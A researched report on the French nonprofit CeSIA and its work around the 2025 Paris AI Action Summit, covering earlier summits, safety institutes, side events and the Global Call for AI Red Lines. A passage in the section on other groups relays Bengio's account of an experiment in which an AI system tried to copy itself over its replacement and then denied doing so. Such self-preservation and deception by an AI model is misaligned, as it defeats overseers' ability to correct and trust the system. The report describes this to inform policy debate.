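# CeSIA and the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

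## What are CeSIA and the Paris AI Action Summit?

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a small Paris nonprofit that does education, research and policy work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The AI Action Summit was an intergovernmental meeting that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began with the United Kingdom's "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park in November 2023. CeSIA was less than a year old when the Paris summit opened, and its founders gave the summit as one of their reasons for working in France.

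### CeSIA before the summit

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French nonprofit started in January 2022 to turn scientific research toward the century's most pressing problems. EffiSciences picked AI safety, biological risks and climate change. AI safety here means trying to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or lose control of them.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie ran the AI safety unit at EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024, then became CeSIA's executive director. According to his published CV, he trained as an engineer, took a master's degree in machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay and spent a year as technical head of a start-up. At EffiSciences he founded ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in technical AI safety, and taught accredited courses at two elite Paris-area schools, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. Teaching is therefore the oldest part of CeSIA's work, with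 a track record from before 2024. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, the team reported that in two years it had reached more than 1,000 students and steered more than 30 people toward careers in AI safety.

CeSIA says it was created in March 2024, while the funding appeal gives May. The difference matters little because CeSIA was not a separate legal entity at first. Donors gave to EffiSciences, which passed the money on to the new centre. The appeal set out a twelve-month budget of about $338,000, including $212,000 for salaries. The team had already raised $150,000, enough to pay for the heads of research and policy and half of Segerie's post.

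When CeSIA introduced itself on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, it had eight employees, three freelancers and a pool of volunteers. The larger funders it named were all private: Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Swedish foundation. The public money it listed came from Erasmus+, the European Commission's education programme, which paid for some of the ML4Good bootcamps.

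CeSIA divided its work into four lines:

- **Academic field-building:** the university courses, the bootcamps and a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*.
- **AI governance:** advice to French and European institutions, including contributions to the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.
- **Technical research:** chiefly BELLS, a benchmark that tests the monitoring software around a language model instead of the model itself.
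- **Public outreach:** opinion pieces and work with French YouTubers, one of whose videos drew more than three million views by CeSIA's count.

On Manifund, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked why such a small and new organisation (it had eight people) was attempting such different things at once. Florent Berthet, CeSIA's head of operations, conceded that it might have to narrow its focus, but argued that its activities supported one another: the courses brought in volunteers, and the technical tools gave public institutions a reason to talk to CeSIA. Berthet also wrote that CeSIA had not yet begun policy advocacy proper and was still recruiting someone to do it. Its policy work was therefore very new as the summit approached.

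CeSIA had several reasons to work on policy in France. It argued that technical solutions would stall wherever policymakers and the public did not understand the problem. France was about to host the next summit, and it was home to Mistral AI, the leading French developer of large models, and to offices or research centres of Meta, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The French government also favoured open models, which anyone can download and modify. CeSIA worried that future open models would be easier to misuse and harder to control, and might even replicate without human direction.

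In *From Safety To Action*, an analysis of French AI strategy, Hugo Neuillé (2025) recounts how France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the AI Act during its negotiation, arguing that it could be lethal for Mistral and other promising European companies. France pushed for amendments and eventually voted for the act. In their funding appeal, CeSIA's founders had listed France adopting positions that undermined international coordination as one possible result of failure.

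### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States, China and France. They set out their agreement in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published.

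The declaration is mostly about frontier AI. The signatories used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. A model at the frontier in 2023 may therefore no longer be there two years later. The signatories were concerned about both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that the models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the debate about the Paris summit, "frontier-risk safety" means preventing large-scale harm of this kind.

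They made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies in response, and support an international network of research on frontier safety. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism and sets no limits on what developers may build. The UK government reported in *Safety Testing* (2023) that a smaller group of governments met with ten companies, including Mistral AI, in a separate session on safety testing.

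South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and it produced more specific promises. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), with an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Governments wanted proposals ready for discussion ahead of the summit in France.

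Sixteen companies made a parallel set of voluntary promises, the Seoul commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each promised that by the summit in France it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The policy archive AGORA holds the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

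Under such a framework, a company first assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explains how it chose them. It then says which safeguards will keep the model below those thresholds, and what it will do if the safeguards fall short. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, but each company would set its own thresholds, and the text contains no penalty for missing the deadline. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened in Paris.

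### AI safety institutes, INESIA and the International AI Safety Report

The early summits also encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks so that states do not have to depend entirely on what developers report about their own products. The UK announced the first around the Bletchley summit. The United States followed, and Neuillé reports that Japan, South Korea and Canada launched theirs at the Seoul summit.

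France opened its counterpart, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, days before its own summit. INESIA brings together four existing public bodies: the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise lead it. Its tasks are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, secure advanced models and support regulation. INESIA has no legal personality, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two Inria staff, so it is closer to a standing arrangement between agencies than to a new agency.

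CeSIA had an interest in how the government's new evaluation body turned out. Before the summit, it wrote that it was advising the government on the body and had close links with LNE, which it expected to set the body up. LNE became one of the body's four members, and the leadership includes the state's defence and security secretariat.

The International AI Safety Report surveys the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley summit and saw an interim version before the Seoul summit, where they said they looked forward to the next edition in time for the French summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and Turing Award winner, supervised the work, which had more than a hundred contributors. The report was modeled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which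 give governments a common account of the science.

Bengio presented the first full report at the ENS in Paris shortly before the summit. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, he said that fake and misleading content was already a widely acknowledged risk, and that evidence of others, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was steadily appearing. He described a possible loss of human control over AI systems as a longer-term risk. He also gave his own advice to governments, calling for heavier international regulation.

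### The Paris summit

France changed "safety" to "action" in the event's name. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI, gave two reasons in a podcast interview that Neuillé quotes. She said that discussions of safety tend to focus on risks and keep people from "being on the front foot". She also said that, after two summits, the hosts wanted to show that "you're not just meeting to meet".

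The agenda widened accordingly. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI (other English texts use "public interest AI"), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the subject of the whole Bletchley summit, was now part of the "trust in AI" theme. The organisers also named three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance.

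Preparation had begun in summer 2024, when more than 800 people from companies, universities, public bodies and NGOs started to meet in contact groups. A steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions advised the hosts. The summit itself closed a longer summit week:

| Date (February 2025) | Programme |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | International scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris |
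| 8–9 | Cultural weekend, open to the public |
| 10 | Forum at the Grand Palais for governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| 11 | Plenary session of heads of state and government; more than 100 events on the margins, including a business day |

*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas the British had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people. CSIS judged that the larger format made consensus harder to reach but suited France's aim of attracting interest and investment. It reports that France received investment pledges of more than €109 billion, spread over several years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke at the summit of a total of €200 billion for Europe as a whole.

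The leaders' meeting ended with the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement). Its priorities include closing digital divides and avoiding market concentration, and it addresses safety briefly near the end. The concrete measures included a platform and incubator for public interest AI, which nine countries founded, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

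Counts of the signatories differ. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), dated 11 February 2025, contains the official list of 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English text from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists the same 60. News reports that give 58 leave out the two regional bodies, while CSIS counts 61 without naming the extra one. The Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the Élysée said on 11 February that more countries might still sign.

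China and India signed the summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government wanted more on global governance and national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye, which had also joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, are not on the official list of signatories either.

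## What did CeSIA organise and publish around the summit?

CeSIA made two main arguments in public between July 2024 and February 2025. It wanted the new AI safety institutes to give governments a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and it wanted red lines, meaning agreed limits on AI behaviour or uses that no developer or state may cross. It made the case for the institutes in an OECD blog post and again at its official side event on 11 February. Red lines came up at a symposium in October 2024 and in an op-ed. Nearly all the evidence for these activities comes from CeSIA, its executive director or its partner, Sorbonne University.

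### The OECD blog post on AI safety institutes

The earliest dated piece appeared on 29 July 2024 on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Alexandre Variengien, a co-founder of CeSIA, wrote it with Charles Martinet, who taught governance at a CeSIA tutorial that October. CeSIA counts the post as its own work, but the OECD attached a note that the opinions were the authors' alone.

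Variengien and Martinet (2024) argued in *AI Safety Institutes* that governments need to understand for themselves what advanced models can do. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or where its abilities end, so a safeguard that works today may fail on the next generation of models. Developers run their own tests, but they don't follow a common standard. Some tests, especially those related to national security, require sensitive information that only government bodies may handle.

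The more ambitious part of *AI Safety Institutes* concerns cooperation between countries. The paper suggests that the institutes could help scientists worldwide agree on what models can do and how to test them, and that governments could use this agreement. For example, many rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the institutes could make those cut-offs compatible across borders. They could also help define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, as governments had agreed to do at Seoul, contribute to the International AI Safety Report, and advise their governments in G7 and G20 talks.

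The paper acknowledged several obstacles. Test results can be commercially sensitive or affect national security, which makes them hard to share. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to extensive access to models, but institutes elsewhere may have to rely on whatever access companies offer. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model also learns less than one who can inspect its internal workings. Public bodies also have to compete with rich AI companies for staff, which is partly why the UK institute had opened an office in San Francisco.

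At the time, France belonged to the international network of institutes launched at the Seoul summit but, like Germany, Italy and Australia, had not yet announced its own. Its institute, INESIA, opened six months later.

### The Paris AI Safety Symposium

On 14 October 2024, Sorbonne University hosted the Paris AI Safety Symposium, a free afternoon event on its Jussieu campus. Yoshua Bengio gave a talk on applying the precautionary principle to AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked what happens if AI research succeeds. Dan Nechita, who had led the technical negotiations on the EU AI Act for the European Parliament, spoke about the geopolitics of AI.

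Accounts of CeSIA's role in the symposium differ. CeSIA wrote in one passage that it organised the event and in another that it co-organised it. Sorbonne Université names Vincent Corruble, of its computer science laboratory LIP6, as the organiser and lists CeSIA as one of three supporters. Corruble had already worked with CeSIA, co-writing the paper on its BELLS benchmark. Segerie's CV lists the symposium under the February 2025 summit, though it took place four months earlier. The symposium had a loose link to the summit through Ima Bello, one of the panel's two moderators, who led work on the summit at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

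The morning session, more clearly CeSIA's own, was a two-hour introduction to AI safety meant mainly for young researchers, and it sold out. Segerie and Markov Grey first discussed when AI might reach human-level intelligence and what might limit language models. Grey then covered the risks, and Segerie covered the technical and policy responses. Martinet spent the last 15 minutes on governance. Much of the material came from the opening chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas*, CeSIA's textbook.

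For the summit, the afternoon's panel discussion is the most relevant part. CeSIA reported "unanimous interest" among the panellists in setting up red lines to manage the risks of AI. The programme lists six panellists:

- Stuart Russell
- Dan Nechita
- Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, a Montreal AI research institute
- Agnès Delaborde of LNE, the French national testing laboratory
- Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, a company that he co-founded
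- Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models

CeSIA did not name any red line that the panel endorsed, and people can be interested in red lines without agreeing where to draw them. Agreement across such a group would be notable, because a state laboratory and a company built on open models have different reasons to be wary of strict limits. The list does not include Bengio, the best-known speaker of the day. Sorbonne University put recordings of the keynotes and the panel online, so anyone can check CeSIA's summary.

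The panel also changed between the announcement and the event. The Sorbonne Center for AI promised "key people" from the British and French safety institutes and from Google DeepMind in its announcement, *Paris AI Safety Symposium*. The final programme lists nobody from the British institute or Google DeepMind.

### The op-ed on red lines

CeSIA also published an op-ed in French, whose title it translates as "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". The op-ed had appeared by the time CeSIA introduced itself on LessWrong, shortly before the summit, but its exact date and the newspaper that ran it are unclear. Bengio's role is also unclear, because CeSIA wrote once that it published the op-ed "with" him and once that he "supported" it. The safer reading is that he endorsed the text.

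CeSIA explained its reasoning more fully a year after the Paris summit. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter about the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, it objected that the final declaration rested on voluntary principles, which states and companies can sidestep or ignore. It preferred a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspection missions. An equivalent for AI could set common red lines and verify that everyone respected them. The 2024 op-ed may not have called for inspections.

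The idea later grew into the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal that Segerie initiated. In a comment under *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one of the people behind the appeal recalled that some of the team had expected to finish "in 10 days after the French summit".

### The Turing Dialogues

In the same introduction on LessWrong, CeSIA invited readers to meet it in January and February 2025 at the Turing Dialogues on AI Governance, a series of round tables. It had already held round tables with the OECD, Mistral AI, Mozilla, Mila and several French public bodies, including the data protection regulator CNIL and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Some of these were probably earlier Turing Dialogues, since CeSIA published a chart of organisations that had taken part in the series. There appears to be no public programme for the planned sessions, so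 their exact dates, speakers and conclusions are unknown.

CeSIA called the series an official side event of the summit, which seems to conflict with the summit's rules. The charter for side events required all of them to take place on 11 February, in or near Paris. Organisers of evening events could apply to a separate programme that ran from 6 to 11 February, but this would still exclude anything in January. Perhaps CeSIA considered its 11 February event part of the series, and only that event had official status. However, CeSIA did not use the name Turing Dialogues when it invited people to that event.

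### Summit week and the official side event of 11 February

CeSIA also had a connection to Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP), a catalogue of technical means for making AI safer, which launched on 9 February according to the OECD. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, a public policy school in Dubai, led the work. GRASP was part of a larger project called SAFE, run under the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. CeSIA says it collaborated on SAFE, which was meant to pair each risk in a map of AI risks with possible solutions. It is unclear how much CeSIA contributed to GRASP itself. Segerie also mentions contributing to an India–France round table on AI policy at Sciences Po, a Paris university. He lists it with the summit but gives no date.

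CeSIA held its own official event, "Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks: the role of the AI Safety Institutes", on 11 February, the day of the leaders' plenary session. It took place in Sorbonne University's building at 17 rue de la Sorbonne. Sorbonne Center for AI's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* describes it as CeSIA's initiative, co-organised with the university. The event was one of around 100 side events that CSIS counted over about ten days.

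A committee from the summit team reviewed each application for official status against the AI Action Summit's charter. The status brought organisers fairly little. They could use the summit's logo, but they had to cover their own costs, charge no entry fee and promote the summit and its objectives. Official status did not mean that the French government agreed with the speakers.

CeSIA argued in its invitation that countries need scientific agreement on the main risks of general-purpose AI before they can govern it well. It said the network of institutes was unusually well placed to build that agreement internationally and bring it into policy debates, because the institutes combine technical expertise with a direct connection to policymakers.

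This might help when, for example, two governments test whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, but use different methods and reach opposite conclusions. Ministers can then cite whichever result supports their existing view of regulation. If the institutes agree on a method and run the test together, ministers have less room to dispute the facts, though they may still disagree about what to do.

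Other people at the summit saw the same problem. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, held an event on AI safety on 11 February, with speakers including Audrey Plonk of the OECD and Denise Wong of Singapore's AI safety institute. All the panellists named the lack of global scientific consensus on AI risks, and on how to evaluate and reduce them, as the most pressing challenge. The summit's organisers had similarly written in their charter that "there cannot be any shared governance if there is no shared understanding". CeSIA's thesis therefore fitted the official programme, but its more demanding proposal, red lines, appears in neither the title nor the description of the event.

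The network was still new. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* says that the network's technical experts were due to meet for the first time in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, less than three months before the side event. The initial members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. France's own institute was eleven days old at the time of the side event, and the "initial outcomes" that CeSIA proposed to discuss can only have been early.

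China's absence from the international network is a bigger problem for the thesis. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which Martinet co-wrote, mentions a Chinese AI Safety Network among the institutions that may play a similar role to the institutes. But the Chinese network was not a member of the international one, so agreement among the members would still leave out one of the leading AI powers.

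It is also uncertain whether scientific consensus would lead to policy. The United Kingdom and the United States were the first two countries to set up AI safety institutes, and both declined to sign the Paris statement on the day of CeSIA's event. Better shared evidence about AI risks might not have settled either government's objections to the text.

The Sorbonne Center for AI gives the event's hours as 10:30 to 12:30, while CeSIA's registration form gives 11:00 to 12:00. It is also uncertain who spoke. The university announced the UK institute and unnamed specialists in AI governance as participants, and marked INESIA and the EU AI Office as "subject to change". CeSIA's form lists no speakers.

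Segerie gives a different list in his CV, where he writes that CeSIA hosted an official side event at the summit with GovAI, METR and the UN. GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and METR is an American nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models. He gives no title or date, but he most likely means the 11 February event. The two lists could both be right, because people from GovAI or METR would count as governance specialists. Or the line-up may have changed, as it had for the October symposium. His entry names none of the institutes that the discussion was about.

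Neither CeSIA nor Sorbonne University appears to have published a final programme, a recording or a report of the discussion, and no CeSIA newsletter or website post with this information has been found from January to March 2025. The summit's charter required the organisers of each side event to submit a paper on its results afterwards, so if CeSIA complied, the French summit team should have received a written account of the morning.

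## How did CeSIA work with other civil society groups?

Before the summit, CeSIA contributed to other groups' work mainly by making a submission to a consultation that five organisations ran. It knew most of the safety groups that came to Paris in February 2025, but its documented joint projects with them date from before or after summit week. The largest, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, followed seven months later.

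### The consultation before the summit

The consultation's results page on Make.org, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, lists five organisers: Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, The Future Society, the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) and Make.org. The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI governance, CNNum advises the French government on digital policy, and Make.org runs online consultations. The organisers partnered with the French presidency, according to the launch notice, *AI and Democracy*, and invited individuals, academics and civil society organisations to take part.

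The public part ran from 16 September to 4 November 2024. Participants posted short proposals in response to a single question about how AI could serve the public good, then voted for, against or neutral on each other's proposals. The organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), lists 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, of which 502 passed validation. The results page lists 649 proposals.

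To find points of agreement, the organisers picked out proposals with more than 60% of votes in favour. They put proposals below that level in the "controversy zone" if more than 15% of voters opposed them. After a stricter second filter, they grouped similar proposals by hand into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. Anyone could take part, so the results reflect the people who chose to vote and may not match wider public opinion.

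Most of the popular ideas had little to do with frontier AI. Participants wanted better protection of personal data, clear labels on AI-generated content, limits on AI's environmental impact and more use of AI in medical diagnosis. But one popular idea, based on 34 proposals, was to monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control. One participant wanted to "control AI before it controls us". Another, based on 20 proposals, included global ethical rules and regular reports on AI like those on climate change. A complete ban on AI was among the controversial ideas.

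The Future Society led a separate consultation of experts from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations. It counts more than 200 experts, while other accounts speak of more than 200 expert organisations. According to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, the combined results pointed to five priorities:

- **Global governance:** international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and a real role for civil society and the Global South.
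- **Safety standards:** a public report card on AI companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight.
- **Education and work:** a global programme to teach people about AI, and an international task force on disruption to jobs.
- **Environment:** mandatory efficiency standards and a public ranking of AI systems by their environmental performance.
- **Public interest uses:** AI for healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

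OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* describes four fairly concrete safety proposals that drew on its own submission. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops ways to inspect AI systems without exposing private data. One proposal was a report card, meant to fix a weakness of the earlier summits, where companies had made promises that nobody had a mechanism to check. Another was for the international network of AI safety institutes to turn its priorities into shared testing protocols, with a coordinating body to organise joint tests. The contributors also wanted international auditing standards that would cover a model before and after its release.

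Before the summit, CeSIA wrote that the final report presented to the organisers cited its contribution 11 times. Segerie (2026) repeats the figure in his CV. Neither says which proposals the citations supported, and the summaries by The Future Society and OpenMined do not mention CeSIA.

The proposal for joint testing by the institutes is the closest match to CeSIA's known views, since two people from CeSIA had argued in July 2024 for closer cooperation between the institutes. However, OpenMined says its own submission inspired the proposal, and several contributors may well have asked for the same thing. Eleven citations would suggest that the report's editors found CeSIA's submission useful, but they could have cited it for background facts as easily as for recommendations.

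### Safety groups in Paris and their links to CeSIA

At least five other organisations concerned with large-scale AI risks were active around the summit. CeSIA had a documented link to each, though some links were slight.

| Group | Activity around the summit | Documented link to CeSIA |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Co-organised a side event on civil society and AI governance on 11 February | Led the expert consultation to which CeSIA contributed; later co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines |
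| Future of Life Institute | Sent recommendations to the summit's organisers | Co-hosted the October 2024 symposium |
| SaferAI, a French nonprofit working on AI risk management | Held side events at the OECD | Siméon Campos of SaferAI was an adviser to CeSIA |
| FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit | Held a security forum for about 200 people on 9 February | Co-organised a workshop with CeSIA in London in March 2026 |
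| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | Held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February | Workshop on red lines in Paris in February 2026 |

The best-documented joint event is the October 2024 symposium at Sorbonne University. In its recommendations for the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024) says it also co-hosted the symposium. The institute's other preparations for the summit included a series of breakfasts on AI safety and a newsletter about the summit. It sent the organisers interim recommendations in November and a final version later. There is no sign that CeSIA helped to write them. The institute says its purpose is to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", which is close to CeSIA's own aim.

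CeSIA was linked to SaferAI through Campos, who had co-founded EffiSciences, the nonprofit from which CeSIA grew. CeSIA listed him as an adviser shortly before the summit. Its board and advisers also included people from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, the European Network for AI Safety, the French AI company LightOn and Anthropic. These ties would have made it easy for CeSIA to exchange information with other groups, but they don't show that the groups worked on a joint project during summit week.

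CeSIA and SaferAI both had ties to the OECD. CeSIA had worked with the OECD on how to set quantitative risk thresholds, and Segerie had belonged to its network of AI experts since 2024. SaferAI held events at the OECD. CeSIA does not list those events, the IASEAI conference or FAR.AI's forum among its own activities, though people from CeSIA may have attended all three. Segerie reports joint work with FAR.AI and an IASEAI workshop, but both came a year later. At the London workshop, representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers compared their risk thresholds and discussed how to bring them closer together.

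CeSIA and The Future Society, which would later run a global campaign together, were at separate events on 11 February, the main morning of the summit. CeSIA held an official side event on scientific evidence. Renaissance Numérique (2025) reports that it gathered close to 100 experts that morning for another official side event, "Global AI Governance: Empowering Civil Society", on how civil society could influence AI policy. Its six partners included The Future Society, Wikimedia France and the Avaaz Foundation, but not CeSIA.

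GovAI and METR are the only outside safety groups that CeSIA may have worked with during the summit week. Segerie names both as participants in CeSIA's side event. CSIS observed that, while industry and investors looked for business, everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Many organisers ran parts of that separate summit.

### What other groups wanted from the summit

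Not all the civil society groups that came to Paris shared CeSIA's priorities. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit with offices in Berlin and Zurich, works mainly on harms that automated systems already cause, such as discrimination, and on AI's environmental impact. For a group like this, a summit devoted to future catastrophic risks could leave out the people AI was already affecting. CeSIA, by contrast, was concerned that governments might deal with familiar problems and be unprepared for much more capable models.

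Some groups cared most about who had a say. In a report published just before the summit, Renaissance Numérique (2025) asked the organisers for three measures to strengthen civil society's role in global AI governance. The first was a more open process for choosing civil society members of expert groups, including those that write technical standards or advise the European Commission. This change would help safety organisations as much as digital rights groups, but the request does not cover which risks should come first.

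More than 40 organisations made a sharper complaint in an open letter, presented in Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*. They wrote that governments too often do no more than consult civil society, taking its views into account only after decisions are made, "in a performative and tick-the-box manner". The Future Society, by contrast, had called the pre-summit consultation a new standard for inclusive policymaking. These views could both be right. The consultation reached far more people than those for earlier summits, but its organisers could only pass the results to the summit's working groups and had no power over what governments did with them.

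The division between present harms and future risks was not always clear. Renaissance Numérique held its AI safety event of 11 February with Microsoft, Impact AI and the law firm August Debouzy as partners. According to Renaissance Numérique's *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025), Yoshua Bengio told the audience about experiments in which an AI system learned from documents that a new version would replace it. The system tried to copy itself over the new version, then denied having done so. Bengio said companies invested too little in safety because they were competing on capabilities, and suggested that legal liability could change their incentives.

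The panel that followed also discussed participation. Its members warned that AI could harm marginalised countries in different ways and that policymakers often fail to hear people from the Global South. Audrey Plonk of the OECD rejected the choice between safety and prosperity that some summit speakers had offered. CeSIA could have agreed with nearly all of this.

The French counter-report *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France") came from people who shared CeSIA's fear of extreme risks but took a more confrontational approach. It responded to the government's AI Commission, whose co-chair, Anne Bouverot, later prepared the summit. The English summary, *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, objects that the commission had no AI safety experts and was dominated by industry representatives who favoured fast, lightly regulated development. The group asked the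 government to remove conflicts of interest from the commission, consult safety experts at once, publish an addendum on the risks the commission had ignored and open a public debate. They saw the summit as a chance for France to lead on safety.

The commission had proposed a World AI Organisation to evaluate and oversee AI systems, as the organisers of the citizens' consultation noted. Even if that proposal was sensible, it does not answer the counter-report's complaint that too many of the commission's members had a stake in the outcome.

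CeSIA tried to influence the same institutions from the inside. It advised the government, held round tables, and gave presentations on AI risks at the offices of regulators and companies. This gave it access that the people who wrote the counter-report probably lacked. It also gave CeSIA a reason to be careful in public, since it depended on the goodwill of the people it hoped to persuade. The two approaches can help each other, since outsiders can raise the pressure to act and insiders can propose specific measures, but there is no evidence that CeSIA coordinated with the people who wrote the counter-report.

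### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, during the annual high-level meetings of the UN General Assembly. Segerie, who co-leads the call, also wrote an article on red lines for the OECD's AI policy website with Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and spoke at the 2024 symposium.

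The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. The call was easier to sign because it did not settle where the lines should be and because it named a range of dangers, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. A group that worried mainly about present harms could support it without accepting CeSIA's view of frontier AI. Governments would still have to do the hard part, agreeing on exact prohibitions and on how to check that others respect them.

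More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and more than 70 organisations supported the call at its launch. In 2026 Segerie still gave the total as more than 200, including 12 Nobel laureates and ten former heads of state. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa presented the call at the UN General Assembly, and Bengio drew attention to it at the Security Council.

Neither Segerie nor The Future Society traces the call to the Paris summit. The closest link is the online comment by a team member, who recalled that some colleagues had expected to finish within days of the summit. This suggests that work on the call was under way by about February 2025, but not that the summit or its outcome prompted the work. CeSIA had already published its op-ed on red lines in 2024.

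The organisers then turned to the question that the call had left open. The Future Society made the campaign one of the starting points for its 2025 Athens Roundtable, held in London with more than 140 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) came out of that meeting. In February 2026 Segerie convened a workshop on the same subject at the New Delhi summit, with officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. Segerie reports that participants at the IASEAI workshop that month reached consensus on the political obstacles to red lines.

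CeSIA was disappointed that the New Delhi summit ended with voluntary principles. As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached the enforceable international agreement demanded in the call.

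## Did the summit sideline frontier-risk safety, as CeSIA and others argued?

The summit did sideline frontier-risk safety in its negotiated text. In the Paris statement, leaders made no commitment on severe risks from frontier AI and did not record whether companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul. But safety work continued during summit week at side events and in a cybersecurity exercise.

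### CeSIA's verdict

Neither CeSIA nor Segerie is known to have made a statement judging the summit during the week it took place. The earliest clear verdict is in CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter sent in spring 2026, shortly before a G7 ministerial meeting on 29 May. CeSIA quoted Emmanuel Macron's words at the summit, "Europe will accelerate, France will accelerate", and added that they came "without any significant progress on international coordination regarding risks".

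CeSIA criticized the summit's results, arguing that governments were not much better coordinated on AI risks afterward than before. This is a narrower complaint than saying that France pushed safety aside. CeSIA made it more than a year after the summit, while urging France to use its G7 presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety.

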